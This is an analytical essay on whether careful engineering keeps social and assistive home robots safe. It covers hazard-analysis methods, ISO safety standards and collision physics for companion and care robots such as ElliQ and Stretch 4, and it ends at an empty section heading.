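# Whether careful engineering keeps social and assistive robots safe

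## The robots and the argument that design can make them safe

A social robot interacts with people through speech, gesture, gaze or touch. An assistive robot helps a person with daily life, by coaching and reminding or by physical work such as feeding and fetching. Many robots do both. The people who live with them are often old, ill or very young, so some cannot move out of the way of a robot's arm, and some will not notice if a robot tells them the wrong dose of medicine. Designers argue that careful engineering can deal with these risks, and that a robot will stay beneficial if its body is light and slow, its list of permitted actions is short and its personality is honest.

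### Robots that talk, roll and walk

Robots vary greatly in how much there is to engineer. ElliQ, a tabletop companion from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, has relatively little. It looks like a small lamp with a swivelling head, next to a touch screen. It only talks, but it often starts the conversation, greeting people who enter the room, suggesting stretching and reminding them to take their medicine. *Forget Gen Z* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) profiles Anthony Niemiec, an 88-year-old widower who has had an ElliQ for about four years and sometimes has to tell it to leave him alone for a while. Subscriptions start at $40 a month, plus a $250 initiation fee.

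ElliQ will not knock Niemiec over. It could still tell him something false about a pill, or crowd out human company, and the company takes the risk of overdependence seriously. Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues (2026), in *Building a companion*, reproduce its code of ethics, under which the robot limits how often it approaches the user each day. (Two of the paper's authors work for Intuition Robotics.)

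Brian and Brenda Marquis, both 59, live in Durham, New Hampshire, with a robot that could physically hurt someone. O'Brien (2026) describes the wheeled machine, which they call Robbie, in *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support*, a report for the Associated Press. Robbie is a Stretch 4, which the Californian company Hello Robot launched in May 2026 at nearly $30,000, and a University of New Hampshire laboratory is testing it in their apartment. Brian has dementia and a brain injury from a car crash. Several times a day, Robbie rolls out of the hallway to lead him through an exercise video or remind him to eat, drink or take his medicine. It reminds him to wash only once he has gone into the bathroom. Like ElliQ, Robbie mostly talks, but it also drives around the home, and the standard Stretch 4 has a telescoping arm that can hold out a bottle so someone can drink through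 a straw. Brenda, who uses a motorised wheelchair, told O'Brien that she can now leave Brian with Robbie and buy groceries herself.

Humanoids, robots with a roughly human shape, can also trip and fall on people. O'Brien (2026), in *Not ready for robots in homes?*, described one called Sprout, which nods its rectangular head, raises its eyebrows and offers a gripper to shake. Its designers wanted it to seem approachable, but that doesn't prevent falls. A two-legged robot needs working control just to stand, whereas a wheeled base usually stays upright when its software crashes. The company 1X markets a humanoid called the NEO for the home, but O'Brien judged humanoids still far from useful in most homes and a physical danger to people with limited mobility.

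The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports that suppliers sold almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, 37% more than the year before. Most were mass-market household machines. Sales of professional service robots rose 24% to almost 250,000, nearly half of them for transport and logistics. Suppliers also sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids (taller than 140 cm) to commercial and professional users. These often need a remote operator to steer them or take over when they fail. The figures cover a sample of 238 suppliers and are not scaled up to the whole industry. The announcement doesn't list companion or care robots separately, so the 34.2 million figure doesn't show how many people live with robots like ElliQ or Robbie. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) cites a projection of around 82,000 humanoid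 shipments for 2026, but that figure comes from a different count, so comparing it with the 7,000 would not give a growth rate.

### The argument, applied to one robot

A hypothetical robot makes the designers' argument easier to examine. It weighs 30 kg, has wheels and one arm, and moves at up to 0.5 m/s near people. It speaks through a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and reminds a frail 82-year-old woman to take her medicine. It is somewhat lighter and slower than the Stretch 4, a robot already on sale. Hello Robot's *Meet Stretch 4* lists a weight of 46 kg, and Robotic Gizmos' *Stretch 4* lists a top speed of 0.6 m/s for the base. The hypothetical robot could do harm in the ways ElliQ could and also in the ways Robbie could. Because the woman lives alone, nobody else is there to press a stop button or notice a wrong reminder.

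Two terms are needed first. A hazard is a possible source of harm, physical or psychological. A constraint is a limit that the designer builds into the robot's body, behaviour, personality or abilities. The argument then has four premises:

1. The designers can list the hazards.
2. They can remove each hazard, or bound the harm from it, with a constraint.
3. The constraints hold in real use.
4. The residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with the constraints in place, is acceptable.

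If an assistive robot's arm could press a woman's hand against a table, the designers record that hazard, cap the arm's force, check that the cap still works after two years of wear and spilled tea, and judge that the robot's help justifies the remaining risk of a bruise. The argument that design can make the robot safe depends on every one of these steps. No constraint covers a hazard that nobody thought of, and a force cap that drifts with age protects her only while it is new. Speech is harder to treat this way because nobody can write out every sentence a language model might produce. The designers have to list kinds of harmful sentence, such as a wrong dose or a false reassurance about a symptom, and hope that the list is complete.

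Constraints also make robots less useful. Charlie Kemp, Hello Robot's chief technology officer, explained in *Hello Robot’s latest Stretch 4 is bigger, faster, and stronger* (Wessling, 2026) that people with severe mobility impairments often sit in powered wheelchairs, with their heads too high for the older, shorter robot to serve comfortably. The company therefore made the new one bigger. Its arm, lift and base move twice as fast. How much risk is acceptable also depends on the benefit. Henry Evans, who has quadriplegia and does not speak, stated in Hello Robot's launch announcement that Stretch 4 is his only way to interact with his physical surroundings. He might reasonably accept a risk that would be foolish for someone who only needs a spoken reminder.

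To show that engineering *alone* keeps the robot safe, the argument needs a fifth premise: that no supervision, law or skill on the user's part is necessary. Few designers state this outright, and Hello Robot's own documents contradict it. The company's *Stretch 4 Safety Guide* says that the robot is for researchers in controlled indoor settings and lacks the certifications for consumers' homes, and that an experienced person must watch it at all times, ready to stop it. Its *Terms of Sale* make buyers responsible for their own safety and for judging whether they have the skill to use the machine. Aaron Edsinger, the chief executive, told Wessling that the company would not call the robot safety-certified, and Kemp expects to need another version before selling an assistive product.

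The marketers are less careful. On the product page, they promise a robot that can "safely work shoulder to shoulder with people", in the home or the workplace. A family that read only that page could easily come to believe the fifth premise. The Marquises' robot is part of a university trial, not a consumer purchase, but O'Brien does not report whether anyone at the laboratory watches it while Brenda is at the shops.

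### Where the argument comes from

The oldest source of the argument that design can make robots safe is the safety engineering of ordinary machines. Under ISO 12100, the general international standard for machine safety, designers identify the hazards, estimate the risks and then reduce them in a fixed order. They first change the machine itself to remove or reduce the hazard. They then add protective devices, such as guards, sensors and stops, for hazards that design cannot remove. Last, they provide instructions and warnings about the remaining risks. ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, uses the same order.

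The order makes sense because each step down relies on more things going right. A 30 kg robot does not get heavier when something malfunctions, but a contact sensor can fail, and a warning works only if somebody reads it, remembers it and can act on it.

Stretch 4 uses all three kinds of measure. Most of its mass sits low in the base, and its main joints use a gear ratio of only about 5:1, which softens accidental impacts. It also has protective functions. The lift could in theory push with more than 200 newtons, roughly the weight of a 20 kg load, so the software stops it when the force passes a threshold, and the base is not allowed to drive fast while the lift is high. There is also a stop button, but Hello Robot warns that it is not equivalent to an industrial emergency stop and makes no guarantees about it. Finally, the company instructs users to keep long hair away from the rollers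 at the shoulder and to keep the robot at least three metres from any stairs, which would rule out the hallway in many two-storey houses.

Edsinger relies most heavily on safe design. "You can't cheat physics when it comes to robot safety," he said in Hello Robot's launch announcement. He argued that a full-size humanoid can become dangerous when a system fails, while a compact body that stores little energy stays much safer when things go wrong, "as they invariably will". This is the designers' strongest argument because it does not depend on the software working. But it covers only part of the robot. The limits on speed and force are settings, and Hello Robot warns that users who modify the machine can enable unsafe speeds and forces. The three-step order also does not support the idea that engineering is enough by itself, because its last step leaves the remaining risk to be managed by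 whoever reads the instructions, who in the invented case is a frail woman of 82.

*Defining Socially Assistive Robotics* (Feil-Seifer and Matarić, 2005) separated robots that help through physical contact from those that help through social interaction alone, and named the second group socially assistive robots. Its main example was stroke recovery. Some therapy robots move the patient's limb, but in one of the most effective therapies a human therapist only reminds and coaches the patient to use the weak arm, without needing to touch it. A robot could do that job by talking. Feil-Seifer and Matarić listed a "significantly decreased safety risk" among the reasons to build such robots, along with easier testing and deployment.

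This is about as strong as a design constraint can be, because a robot that works without touching people cannot squeeze or scratch them, though one on wheels can still run into them. Feil-Seifer and Matarić also came closer than most to the fifth premise. They wrote that such a robot should ideally need no expert operator or extensive training, but they expected the people already providing care to start, stop and configure it. The woman of 82 has no such person in the next room. They also observed that social robots rely on the human tendency to see goals and intentions in even very simple moving objects. That tendency makes coaching without contact work, but it can also lead a user to believe too much of what a robot tells her.

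At a retreat held by two British research councils in September 2010, a group from technology, industry, the arts, law and the social sciences drafted five rules that treat robots as products. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017) later published the rules formally in *Principles of robotics*. The group rejected Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which command robots to protect and obey people, pointing out that a robot cannot know all the ways a human might come to harm and that any real law has to bind the humans who design and use the machine. Their third rule is that robots are products, and that designers should use processes that assure their safety and security. Household appliances and toys already have such processes, including standards, test methods and quality marks, and the group wanted the same for robots before any reached the market.

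This helps the designers because the question becomes whether a product meets its tests rather than whether a robot is good. But the remaining rules make a case for supervision and law, so the principles as a whole support more than safe design. Boden and colleagues hold that humans are always responsible for what a robot does, and that owners and users share this responsibility with manufacturers. A parent who buys a robot for a child, for example, may have to supervise the child. Users may also make robots do things their designers did not foresee. The group wanted people to be able to find out who is legally responsible for any robot, perhaps through a register like the one for cars.

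### What the doubters deny

Hardly anyone disputes that a light, slow robot does less damage than a heavy, fast one. The doubts are about the list of hazards, harms that physical limits cannot prevent, and reliability. Boddington (2017), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, points out that safety depends on how one describes the robot's task, and that its exact task among many people and systems may be hard to identify. The invented robot's task could be to speak a reminder, to make sure that the woman swallows the pill, or to tell her daughter when she does not, and each description produces a different list of hazards. Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, recalls that the academics among the drafters saw the greatest moral hazard in the charisma of robots and in people's eagerness to invest their own identity in machines. Companies and governments could exploit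 this, and limiting the force of a robot's arm would not prevent it. By 2016, Bryson notes, a British standard listed deception and anthropomorphism as hazards, although people still dispute when a friendly manner becomes deceptive. On reliability, Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day still makes 100 mistakes daily. If the woman's robot gave four reminders a day and got 99% of them right, it would get about fifteen wrong in a year.

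## Listing the ways a robot could harm its user

The argument that design can make a robot safe starts from a list of hazards. *Robotics application of ISO 13482 safety related test methods*, from the British standards body BSI, describes tests for personal care robots, but the manufacturer chooses which ones to run, and with what settings, based on its own assessment of the robot's risks. If the maker of the 82-year-old woman's robot never thinks that she might lean on it to stand up, nobody will check whether it rolls away when she does.

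### From intended use to a rating

*Redefining Safety in Light of Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), a critical review of robot standards, quotes the basic definitions from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which is written for committees that draft safety standards. Harm is injury to people, or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a robot that occasionally hurts someone can still count as safe.

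Designers start by defining the robot's intended use and its users. The robot in this invented example reminds one woman to take her medicine, fetches light objects and talks with her, all inside her flat. She is the main user, but her daughter fills the pill box, a neighbour visits with a toddler, and there may be a cat.

They then add foreseeable misuse, which is use they did not intend but could have expected. The woman might hang her handbag on the robot's arm or hold on to the arm as she gets out of a chair. She might also ask the robot whether she can take two tablets today because she forgot yesterday's.

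Next, the engineers go through each task and ask how the robot could omit it, mistime it, misdirect it or overdo it. Suppose the task is to fetch a glass of water for a woman who can't close one hand. If the robot doesn't bring it, she may get up for it herself and fall. If the robot arrives while she is still rising from her chair, it may block her feet. It could offer the glass to the hand she can't close, or push it into her palm too hard.

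Finally, they rate how severe and how likely each harm would be, and deal with the worst combinations first. Severity is usually easier to rate than likelihood. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML*, warns that the information needed to estimate the risk is usually too complex or impossible to obtain. A new kind of robot has no accident record, and nobody has measured how often its users behave in a given way.

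### Guide words

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, is a more systematic way to go through the tasks. Chemical engineers developed it in the 1970s. They pair each quantity in a plant, such as temperature or flow, with a guide word such as "more" or "reverse". "Reverse flow", for example, would mean product running backwards through a pipe. The team then asks what could cause that, what would happen as a result and what protects against it.

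A care robot has no pipes, so Guiochet paired the guide words with parts of UML diagrams, which software engineers use to describe systems. One kind of diagram lists the robot's tasks and the conditions that must hold before, during and after each. Another shows, in order, the messages between person and robot, such as a spoken word or a push on a handle. A third shows the robot's modes and what makes it switch between them.

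Guiochet's running example is MIRAS, a motorised walking frame that helps patients in elderly care centres stand up, walk and sit down. One condition for standing up is that the robot is in front of the patient. Applying the guide word "no" to this condition gives a deviation in which the patient tries to stand while the frame is out of position, strains and perhaps falls. Standing up has nine conditions and the method has six guide words for conditions, which makes 54 possible deviations for a single task.

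The analyst for MIRAS considered 993 deviations in the task conditions and messages, found a meaningful interpretation for 297, and identified 16 distinct hazards. The analysis took less than half a month of one person's work in each of the three robot projects that used the method.

For MIRAS, Guiochet also compared the resulting list of hazards with one that a safety analyst and robot experts had made together in an ordinary workshop. The guide-word analysis identified every hazard on the workshop's list and several others, including a patient falling while the alarm came late or not at all, and the robot getting in the way of medical staff during an emergency.

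This is good evidence that the method beats an unstructured discussion, but weaker evidence that the list was complete, because the comparison was with another list, not with a record of accidents. Guiochet says that no single technique can find all hazards. HAZOP–UML leaves out ordinary machine hazards such as electrocution, which other standards cover. Its diagrams also don't show surroundings such as the level of light, so an analyst could study the woman's robot thoroughly without considering what happens in her hallway at night.

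### The medicine reminder, worked through

The reminder is simple enough to analyse in a small table. In this example, the robot speaks one reminder each morning, the tablet is a blood thinner, and the woman says "yes" once she has taken it. The guide words come from Guiochet's list for messages. The causes, harms and ratings are illustrative guesses.

| What goes wrong | Guide word | Possible causes | Worst plausible harm | Severity | Likelihood |
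|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | "No": the robot never sends the message | Flat battery, lost schedule, robot stuck behind a door | She misses doses and has a stroke | Severe | Occasional |
| Repeated reminder | "More than": the robot sends it too often | A restart wipes the record of the first reminder, or the robot mishears her "yes" | She takes a second dose and bleeds | Severe | Occasional |
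| Wrong person | "Other than": the message goes to the wrong receiver | The robot mistakes her visiting sister for her | The sister, who has memory problems, takes the tablet | Severe | Rare |
| Reminder ignored | "No", applied to the woman's own action | She is asleep, has her hearing aid out or is tired of the robot | She misses doses for days and nobody knows | Severe | Frequent |

The last row illustrates Boddington's point about task descriptions. It appears only if the analyst includes the woman swallowing the tablet as a step in the diagram. If the robot's task ends when it has spoken, an ignored reminder counts as a success.

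Reducing the risk in one row can also increase the risk in another. A designer who worries about ignored reminders will have the robot repeat them until the user answers. That makes a double dose more likely, especially if her memory is poor and she mistakes each reminder for a new instruction. The robot could instead ask her to show it the pill box, but this requires pointing a camera at her medicine. It could also call her daughter after the second attempt, which she may resent.

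One of the MIRAS recommendations would help with the first row. The robot regularly sends a signal to the staff's control panel, which raises an alarm if the signal stops, as it would when the battery goes flat. A care centre has staff to hear the alarm, but the woman lives alone, so her robot's maker would have to find someone to answer it.

### Unsafe control actions

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). She treats accidents as failures to keep a system under control, which can happen even when no part breaks. *An STPA Primer* (2013) lists the steps in order: establishing the foundations, identifying the unsafe control actions, and then identifying their causes.

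An analysis of how a robot could harm its user starts with the harms to prevent, the boundary of the system and a diagram of who controls what. For robots that work beside people in factories, the University of York's guidance lists injury, damage to equipment and long interruptions of work as the hazards, and its diagram includes both the operator and the robot.

Analysts then take each command in the diagram and ask when it would be unsafe. There are four standard possibilities:

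- a controller fails to give a command that the situation requires
- a controller gives a command that is dangerous in that situation
- the command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
- the command stops too soon or goes on too long

Last, they ask why a controller would act in that way. Often it has a false picture of the situation.

For the medicine reminder, the STPA diagram would run from the doctor who prescribes to the daughter who updates the schedule, then to the robot and the woman. Suppose the doctor stops the blood thinner on Tuesday and the daughter hears about it on Friday. For three days the robot gives punctual, clearly spoken reminders to take a drug the woman should no longer take. Nothing has malfunctioned, and none of the four rows in the table covers this case. STPA includes the doctor from the start, which makes the problem easier to notice. A guide-word analyst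 could also have found it by writing "the schedule is up to date" as a condition and pairing it with "no", but would have had little reason to think of that condition from a diagram showing only the woman and her robot.

The guide words have an advantage over STPA in examining the details of an encounter. Guiochet objects that STPA does not model scenarios and that treating users as "controllers" is unclear when people and robots interact. With a step-by-step diagram of a patient rising from a chair, an analyst would naturally ask what happens if she lets go of the handles halfway up. STPA also ties unsafe commands to the harms the team chose at the outset. A team that had listed only injuries to the patient might never have noticed that the walking frame could obstruct a nurse.

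A careful maker would use both HAZOP and STPA, though that may not be enough. Delgado Bellamy, Chance and Caleb-Solly (2021) argue in *Safety assessment review of a dressing assistance robot* that physical help such as dressing involves so many variables, and so much uncertainty about what people will do, that it is hard to cover everything with these methods in a reasonable time and on a reasonable budget.

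### Hazards to confidence and independence

BS 8611 is a British guide to the ethical design of robots, and its current edition dates from 2023. It names ethical hazards such as deception, loss of privacy, loss of human autonomy and addiction to the robot. Menon, Rainer and colleagues point out in *X-HAZOP* (2025) that the guide doesn't describe a process for finding these hazards in a particular robot.

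*EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) keeps the guide words of an ordinary HAZOP but compares the robot's behaviour with what its user expects, rather than with its intended operation. "More", for example, means that the robot does more than the user expected. At a workshop, five participants examined two functions of Ari, a humanoid robot with a touch screen: offering a video call when it classified the user as lonely, and suggesting stretching after a period without movement. The analysis of these functions and Ari's physical design produced 21 entries, two of them for hazards that are not in BS 8611.

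One of these two was erosion of confidence. The robot wrongly concludes from the user's face that she is lonely and keeps offering calls, until she begins to believe she is lonely and trusts her own feelings less. The other was a change in what company means to her, because the robot always presents it as a cure for feeling bad. The five participants were the paper's authors, who acknowledge that this may have biased the results.

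The later paper added a workshop with thirteen school students aged 13 to 17 and a smaller humanoid, Pepper. Menon and colleagues identify a hazard specific to the medicine reminder, which is that the user begins to trust the robot with other medical matters. This hazard is also missing from the four-row table, because it can arise when the reminders work well. After a year of correct reminders, the woman may ask the robot what to do about a pain in her chest, and its language model will probably answer.

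Of the students who answered the question, 75% thought they would have missed at least one hazard without the method. This is their opinion rather than a measurement, and the participants were researchers and teenagers, not the frail older people who use such robots. But the method needs no technical training, so a maker could run it with a group of women in their eighties.

### What ISO 13482 covers

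ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), covers three types of personal care robot in particular: mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots and person carriers. The woman's robot is a mobile servant. BSI's *A guide to the British Standard for personal care robots* gives examples of what such machines do: fetching drinks, picking things up from the floor and helping someone out of bed.

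The standard applies to intended use and to conditions that the maker can reasonably foresee, and where appropriate it also covers pets and property. It excludes toys, medical devices, industrial robots, military robots, machines that fly or travel on water, and anything faster than 20 km/h. It therefore doesn't cover a talking robot sold as a toy, even if a child becomes attached to it. If the maker of the woman's robot let it adjust her doses instead of only reminding her to take them, regulators would probably treat it as a medical device, and the standard would no longer apply.

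ISO is preparing a replacement, titled *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*. It registered the final draft for formal approval in July 2025, and the draft was still in the approval phase in June 2026. By August the testing company Intertek was advertising a webinar on "EN ISO 13482:2026", but that is weak evidence that the standard has been published.

The new version will cover service robots in personal and commercial use but still exclude industrial and medical robots. ISO's *Robotics* (2024), an earlier draft, has clauses on mental stress, the robot's autonomous decisions and whether people notice the robot. That draft has no requirements for carrying people, which would leave little reason to keep one of the three robot types in the 2014 version.

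### Is safety only about injury?

Critics say that standards like this one reduce safety to preventing physical injury. *Redefining Safety in Light of Human-Robot Interaction*, a review, argues more broadly that the concept of safety should include mental health, social interaction, cybersecurity and the way a robot changes over time. Lawmakers and standards committees have traditionally understood safety as protection from physical harm, and the standards for industrial and collaborative robots concentrate on preventing or softening collisions.

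Guide 51 once defined harm as "physical injury", but the committee deleted "physical", partly because "injury" already meant physical damage and partly because it wanted the definition to allow for unreasonable psychological stress. A manufacturer could therefore read the new definition as covering only physical damage or as including psychological stress too.

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, criticises the revision of ISO 13482. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Lee argues that robot and person continually change each other's behaviour, so safety is "not a fixed property of the machine alone". A woman might step back because a robot approaches, and the robot might respond to the free space by coming closer. She could end up backing towards the edge of a rug even though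 no single movement was too fast or too forceful.

Lee accepts that the standard and its related guidance recognise hazards such as unpredictability and wrong autonomous decisions, but argues that they lack binding criteria, test methods and enforcement for the hazards that arise between person and robot. Lee also asks "Whose gait sets the baseline?" and observes that older adults, often the main intended users, are not systematically included in the groups that write the standard.

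Standards writers reasonably reply that a standard can only require what somebody can test. Two laboratories that press the same robot arm against the same gauge should get about the same reading, and a maker whose arm pushes too hard fails. There is no such gauge for whether a widow has started to doubt her own moods. Even for collisions, ISO warned in 2014 that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits existed, though work on such contact limits has continued since. The 2021 review also concedes part of this point, saying that designers have no common protocols for verifying psychological safeguards.

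ISO's 2024 draft fits this reasoning, since most of its hazard clauses, including the one on autonomous decisions, end with a part on verification and validation. Lee's objection must therefore be that the clause on autonomous decisions is too loose about what makers have to verify, not that the committee forgot the subject.

The reply explains why no standard sets a maximum permitted loneliness, but it does not justify leaving out psychological hazards that can be tested. A laboratory can count how often a robot interrupts its user in a day, check whether it repeats a reminder after the user has said "yes", and ask its language model a thousand questions about doses. Where a standard cannot set a number, it can require a procedure. For example, it could require makers to run an ethical hazard workshop with people of the intended age and keep a record for an auditor to check. Lee's demand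 for binding rules is most convincing for requirements like these.

Research on these hazards is also thinner. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025. Most concentrated on physical safety, while fewer dealt with cybersecurity, standards, or social and ethical questions. The review covers humanoids, which can fall on people, so some of this emphasis is sensible. But committees need research before they can write tests, so they will probably have better tests for collisions than for misplaced trust for some time.

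### Can the list ever be complete?

Designers can produce a good list of the physical hazards in a narrow task. The robot has a known set of movements, the guide words require the analyst to consider each one, and the work takes weeks. Designers still cannot show that the list is complete. Guiochet judges the guide words sufficient to find all the major hazards, but bases this on three projects and says that a formal demonstration is impossible.

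Conversation is harder to analyze this way than a scheduled reminder, which is a single message that an analyst can pair with every guide word in a morning. The analyst can list a language model's sentences only by type, and the table will omit any type that nobody thinks of. Researchers may also not be looking very hard for harms. HRI Value Compass' *Welfare*, part of an online guide to values in research on people and robots, reports that the literature offers many instructions for making robots safe but rarely describes the harms themselves.

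Published lists of hazards help, but they have gaps. Across two short workshops, Menon and colleagues counted three hazards missing from the standard BS 8611. Readers may doubt that all three are serious, but a maker who simply copied the standard's list would have missed them all.

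## Limiting weight, speed and force

Gaps in the hazard list matter less if the robot is light, slow and weak. If nobody foresaw that the 82-year-old woman would bend down for a slipper just as the robot set off, it still hits her with at most 3.75 joules, the energy of 30 kg moving at 0.5 m/s. The strength of Edsinger's argument from physics is that the same limit applies whether the cause is a software bug, a misread camera image or a bad plan from the language model.

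The argument is this strong only if the hardware enforces the limits. Energy grows with the square of speed, so if the motors can drive the robot at 1 m/s and software holds it to 0.5 m/s, a software fault could quadruple the energy of a bump. To maintain the limit during such a fault, a designer has to choose motors and gears that can't drive the robot any faster than 0.5 m/s. Tyre grip also limits how hard the robot can push. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, a 30 kg robot can push with at most about 147 newtons before its wheels spin, and weak motors would stall at a lower force.

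### A collision as two masses and a spring

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that work next to people, contains a model for turning "light and slow" into a speed limit. The specification sets a contact limit for each part of the body, which is the highest force or pressure a robot may put on it. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) derive the speed limit step by step in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*.

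In the model, the robot is a mass m_R moving at speed v, the body part is a mass m_H at rest, and the flesh between them is a spring of stiffness k. The force peaks when the spring is most compressed, which is when the robot and body part are moving at the same speed. Total momentum stays the same, so their shared speed is m_R v / (m_R + m_H).

The two masses moving together have less kinetic energy than the robot brought to the collision. The difference is ½μv², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H) is called the reduced mass. The missing energy has gone into compressing the flesh, and a spring under a force F stores F²/2k. Therefore

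½μv² = F²/2k, which gives F = v√(μk).

To find the highest safe speed, the designer sets F to the contact limit and solves for v. Any rebound between the robot and the person doesn't affect the answer, because the flesh has already taken the peak force.

Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, reproduce the specification's values for the body. An adult chest has an effective mass of 40 kg, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and a force limit of 140 N for sustained pressure. The limit doubles to 280 N for contact shorter than half a second. Zanella and colleagues report that ISO carried these limits unchanged into Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025, its current standard for industrial robot applications.

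For the 30 kg robot and the chest, the reduced mass μ is about 17 kg. At 0.5 m/s the peak force is about 327 N, which is over the limit. The robot would have to slow to about 0.43 m/s.

ISO/TS 15066 lets engineers count only half the mass of a robot's moving parts, plus whatever it is carrying. This shortcut is reasonable for an arm bolted to the floor, because its lower joints barely move, but every part of a driving robot moves at full speed. If a maker used it anyway and counted 15 kg instead of 30, the calculated force would be 261 N and the robot would seem to pass.

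### Shins, walls and faces

The chest is also a favourable place to be hit. The same calculation for other parts of the body, and for a woman who can't move back, gives lower speeds:

| Where the robot hits her | Peak force at 0.5 m/s | Contact limit | Highest speed within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, free to move back | 327 N | 280 N | 0.43 m/s |
| Chest, against a wall | 433 N | 140 N | 0.16 m/s |
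| Lower leg, standing | 567 N | 260 N | 0.23 m/s |
| Lower leg, against a bed frame | 671 N | 130 N | 0.10 m/s |
| Face, free to move back | 268 N | 65 N | 0.12 m/s |

A robot on a low wheeled base will usually hit her shins first, and to stay within the shin limit it would have to move at less than half its planned speed. Shins are stiffer than the chest, and the specification assumes a person's full body weight of 75 kg is behind them, because a standing person's leg can't swing out of the way. The face has the lowest limit, with no extra allowance for brief contact. The whole robot could reach her face only if she were near the floor, perhaps after a fall, when she would also most need it to come to her.

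The rows for a trapped body part follow Zanella and colleagues' recommendation to assume that the body part can't move, so the robot's full 30 kg counts, and that the limit for sustained pressure applies. ISO/TS 15066 does not spell out how to treat an impact against a trapped body part, and Kirschner and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, describe four ways to read the standard. For the woman's chest, the choice of force limit and body mass alone can change the permitted speed from 0.16 to 0.43 m/s. Engineers acting in good faith could therefore approve quite different robots, so a maker that claims to comply should also say which reading it used.

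The model also ends at the moment of greatest compression, so it leaves out an unsteady woman's fall afterwards. Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, drove a service robot into an adult dummy and a child dummy at 3.1 m/s. The impact carried a 50% risk of serious chest injury for the child and a 33% risk of a broken shinbone for the adult. Both also risked severe head injuries when they hit the ground. Keeping the speed at impact below 1.5 m/s was one way to bring the risk of injury from the impact itself below 5%. The woman's robot moves at a third of that speed, so it is unlikely to break her leg directly. But a nudge that a younger adult would recover from with one step back could still make her fall, a risk that no contact limit covers.

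### What padding changes

A soft cover takes up some of the energy before the flesh has to. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, add a term to the energy equation for a pad of stiffness k_s that can compress by a distance d:

½μv² = F²/2k + ½k_s d².

AIRSKIN is a commercial robot skin that combines padding with a contact sensor. One study estimates that the pad has a stiffness of 3 N/mm and a compressible thickness of 16 mm over the electronics, where it is harder. A pad like that can absorb about 0.38 joules.

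In the bump against the woman's chest, 2.14 joules go into compression. Her chest can absorb 1.57 joules before the force passes the 280 N limit, so the pad has to absorb the other 0.57. The 16 mm pad isn't quite enough, because it would lower the force only from 327 N to about 297 N. It would raise the safe speed to 0.48 m/s. A 20 mm pad of the same material would keep the force within the limit at 0.5 m/s. At shin height the pad would need to be nearly 40 mm thick, which is bulky, but a designer could fit it.

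Svarny and colleagues also measured 2,250 collisions, using two collaborative arms and one conventional industrial arm. In brief impacts, the padding alone lowered the force by about 40%. Some settings stayed within the force limits at up to four times the speed that ISO/TS 15066 prescribes, so the standard's formula can be very cautious. But when the arm pressed against a fixed target, they could not separate the effect of the skin from the effect of the robots' own collision detection. Their target also imitated the back of a hand, not a shin or a ribcage. They conclude that designers have to measure the forces on the actual machine. For a home robot, that would mean driving it into instrumented dummies at several heights.

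Padding fits the designers' argument well because it works without sensors or software, though someone has to notice when it has torn or hardened.

### Driving and falling

All these calculations assume that the robot stays upright. A standing legged robot that also weighs 30 kg and has its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor stores 30 × 9.81 × 0.9, or about 265 joules, of potential energy. It releases nearly all of that if it topples. The wheeled robot has under 4 joules of kinetic energy at 0.5 m/s, about a seventieth as much.

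If the robot fell on a person, the floor and the robot's joints would absorb some of the energy, but the contact limit for the chest corresponds to less than 2 joules in the flesh. A weight dropped from 0.9 m also lands at about 4.2 m/s, more than eight times the speed limit the designer chose for driving. Slowing the legs down doesn't help much, because gravity sets the speed of the fall.

Because a legged robot needs working control to stand, an emergency stop that cuts its power could itself cause the fall.

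*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorted 126 recorded events between people and humanoids into twelve types. Falls onto a person were the most common, with 18 events, followed by blows from an arm or torso, with 15. Another 12 events involved crushing or pinching during a handover, and 10 involved contact with a swinging leg. This last kind of hazard came to public attention in June 2026, when a robot kicked a child. These are counts of recorded events, so a buyer can't use them to estimate how likely a given robot is to fall on someone in a year.

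Engineers are trying to make robots fall more softly, mostly to protect the robots themselves. *SafeFall* (2025) trained a controller that folds the robot's legs and uses an arm to shield its head and hands. The controller cut the peak contact force by 68.3% in more than 5,000 simulated falls. An arm that swings out to protect the head could still hit someone standing beside the robot.

*Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) describes a protective layer for a humanoid called PM01. In real falls, the layer reduced the area of the robot's surface under more than 10 megapascals from 674.8 to 142.6 cm², and the robot kept working. Ten megapascals is 1,000 newtons on every square centimetre, a pressure that Zanella and colleagues associate with the sharp pain of a needle. The material might well protect a bystander too, but a test of that would have to use the much lower limits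 for human tissue.

### NEO and the Head Injury Criterion

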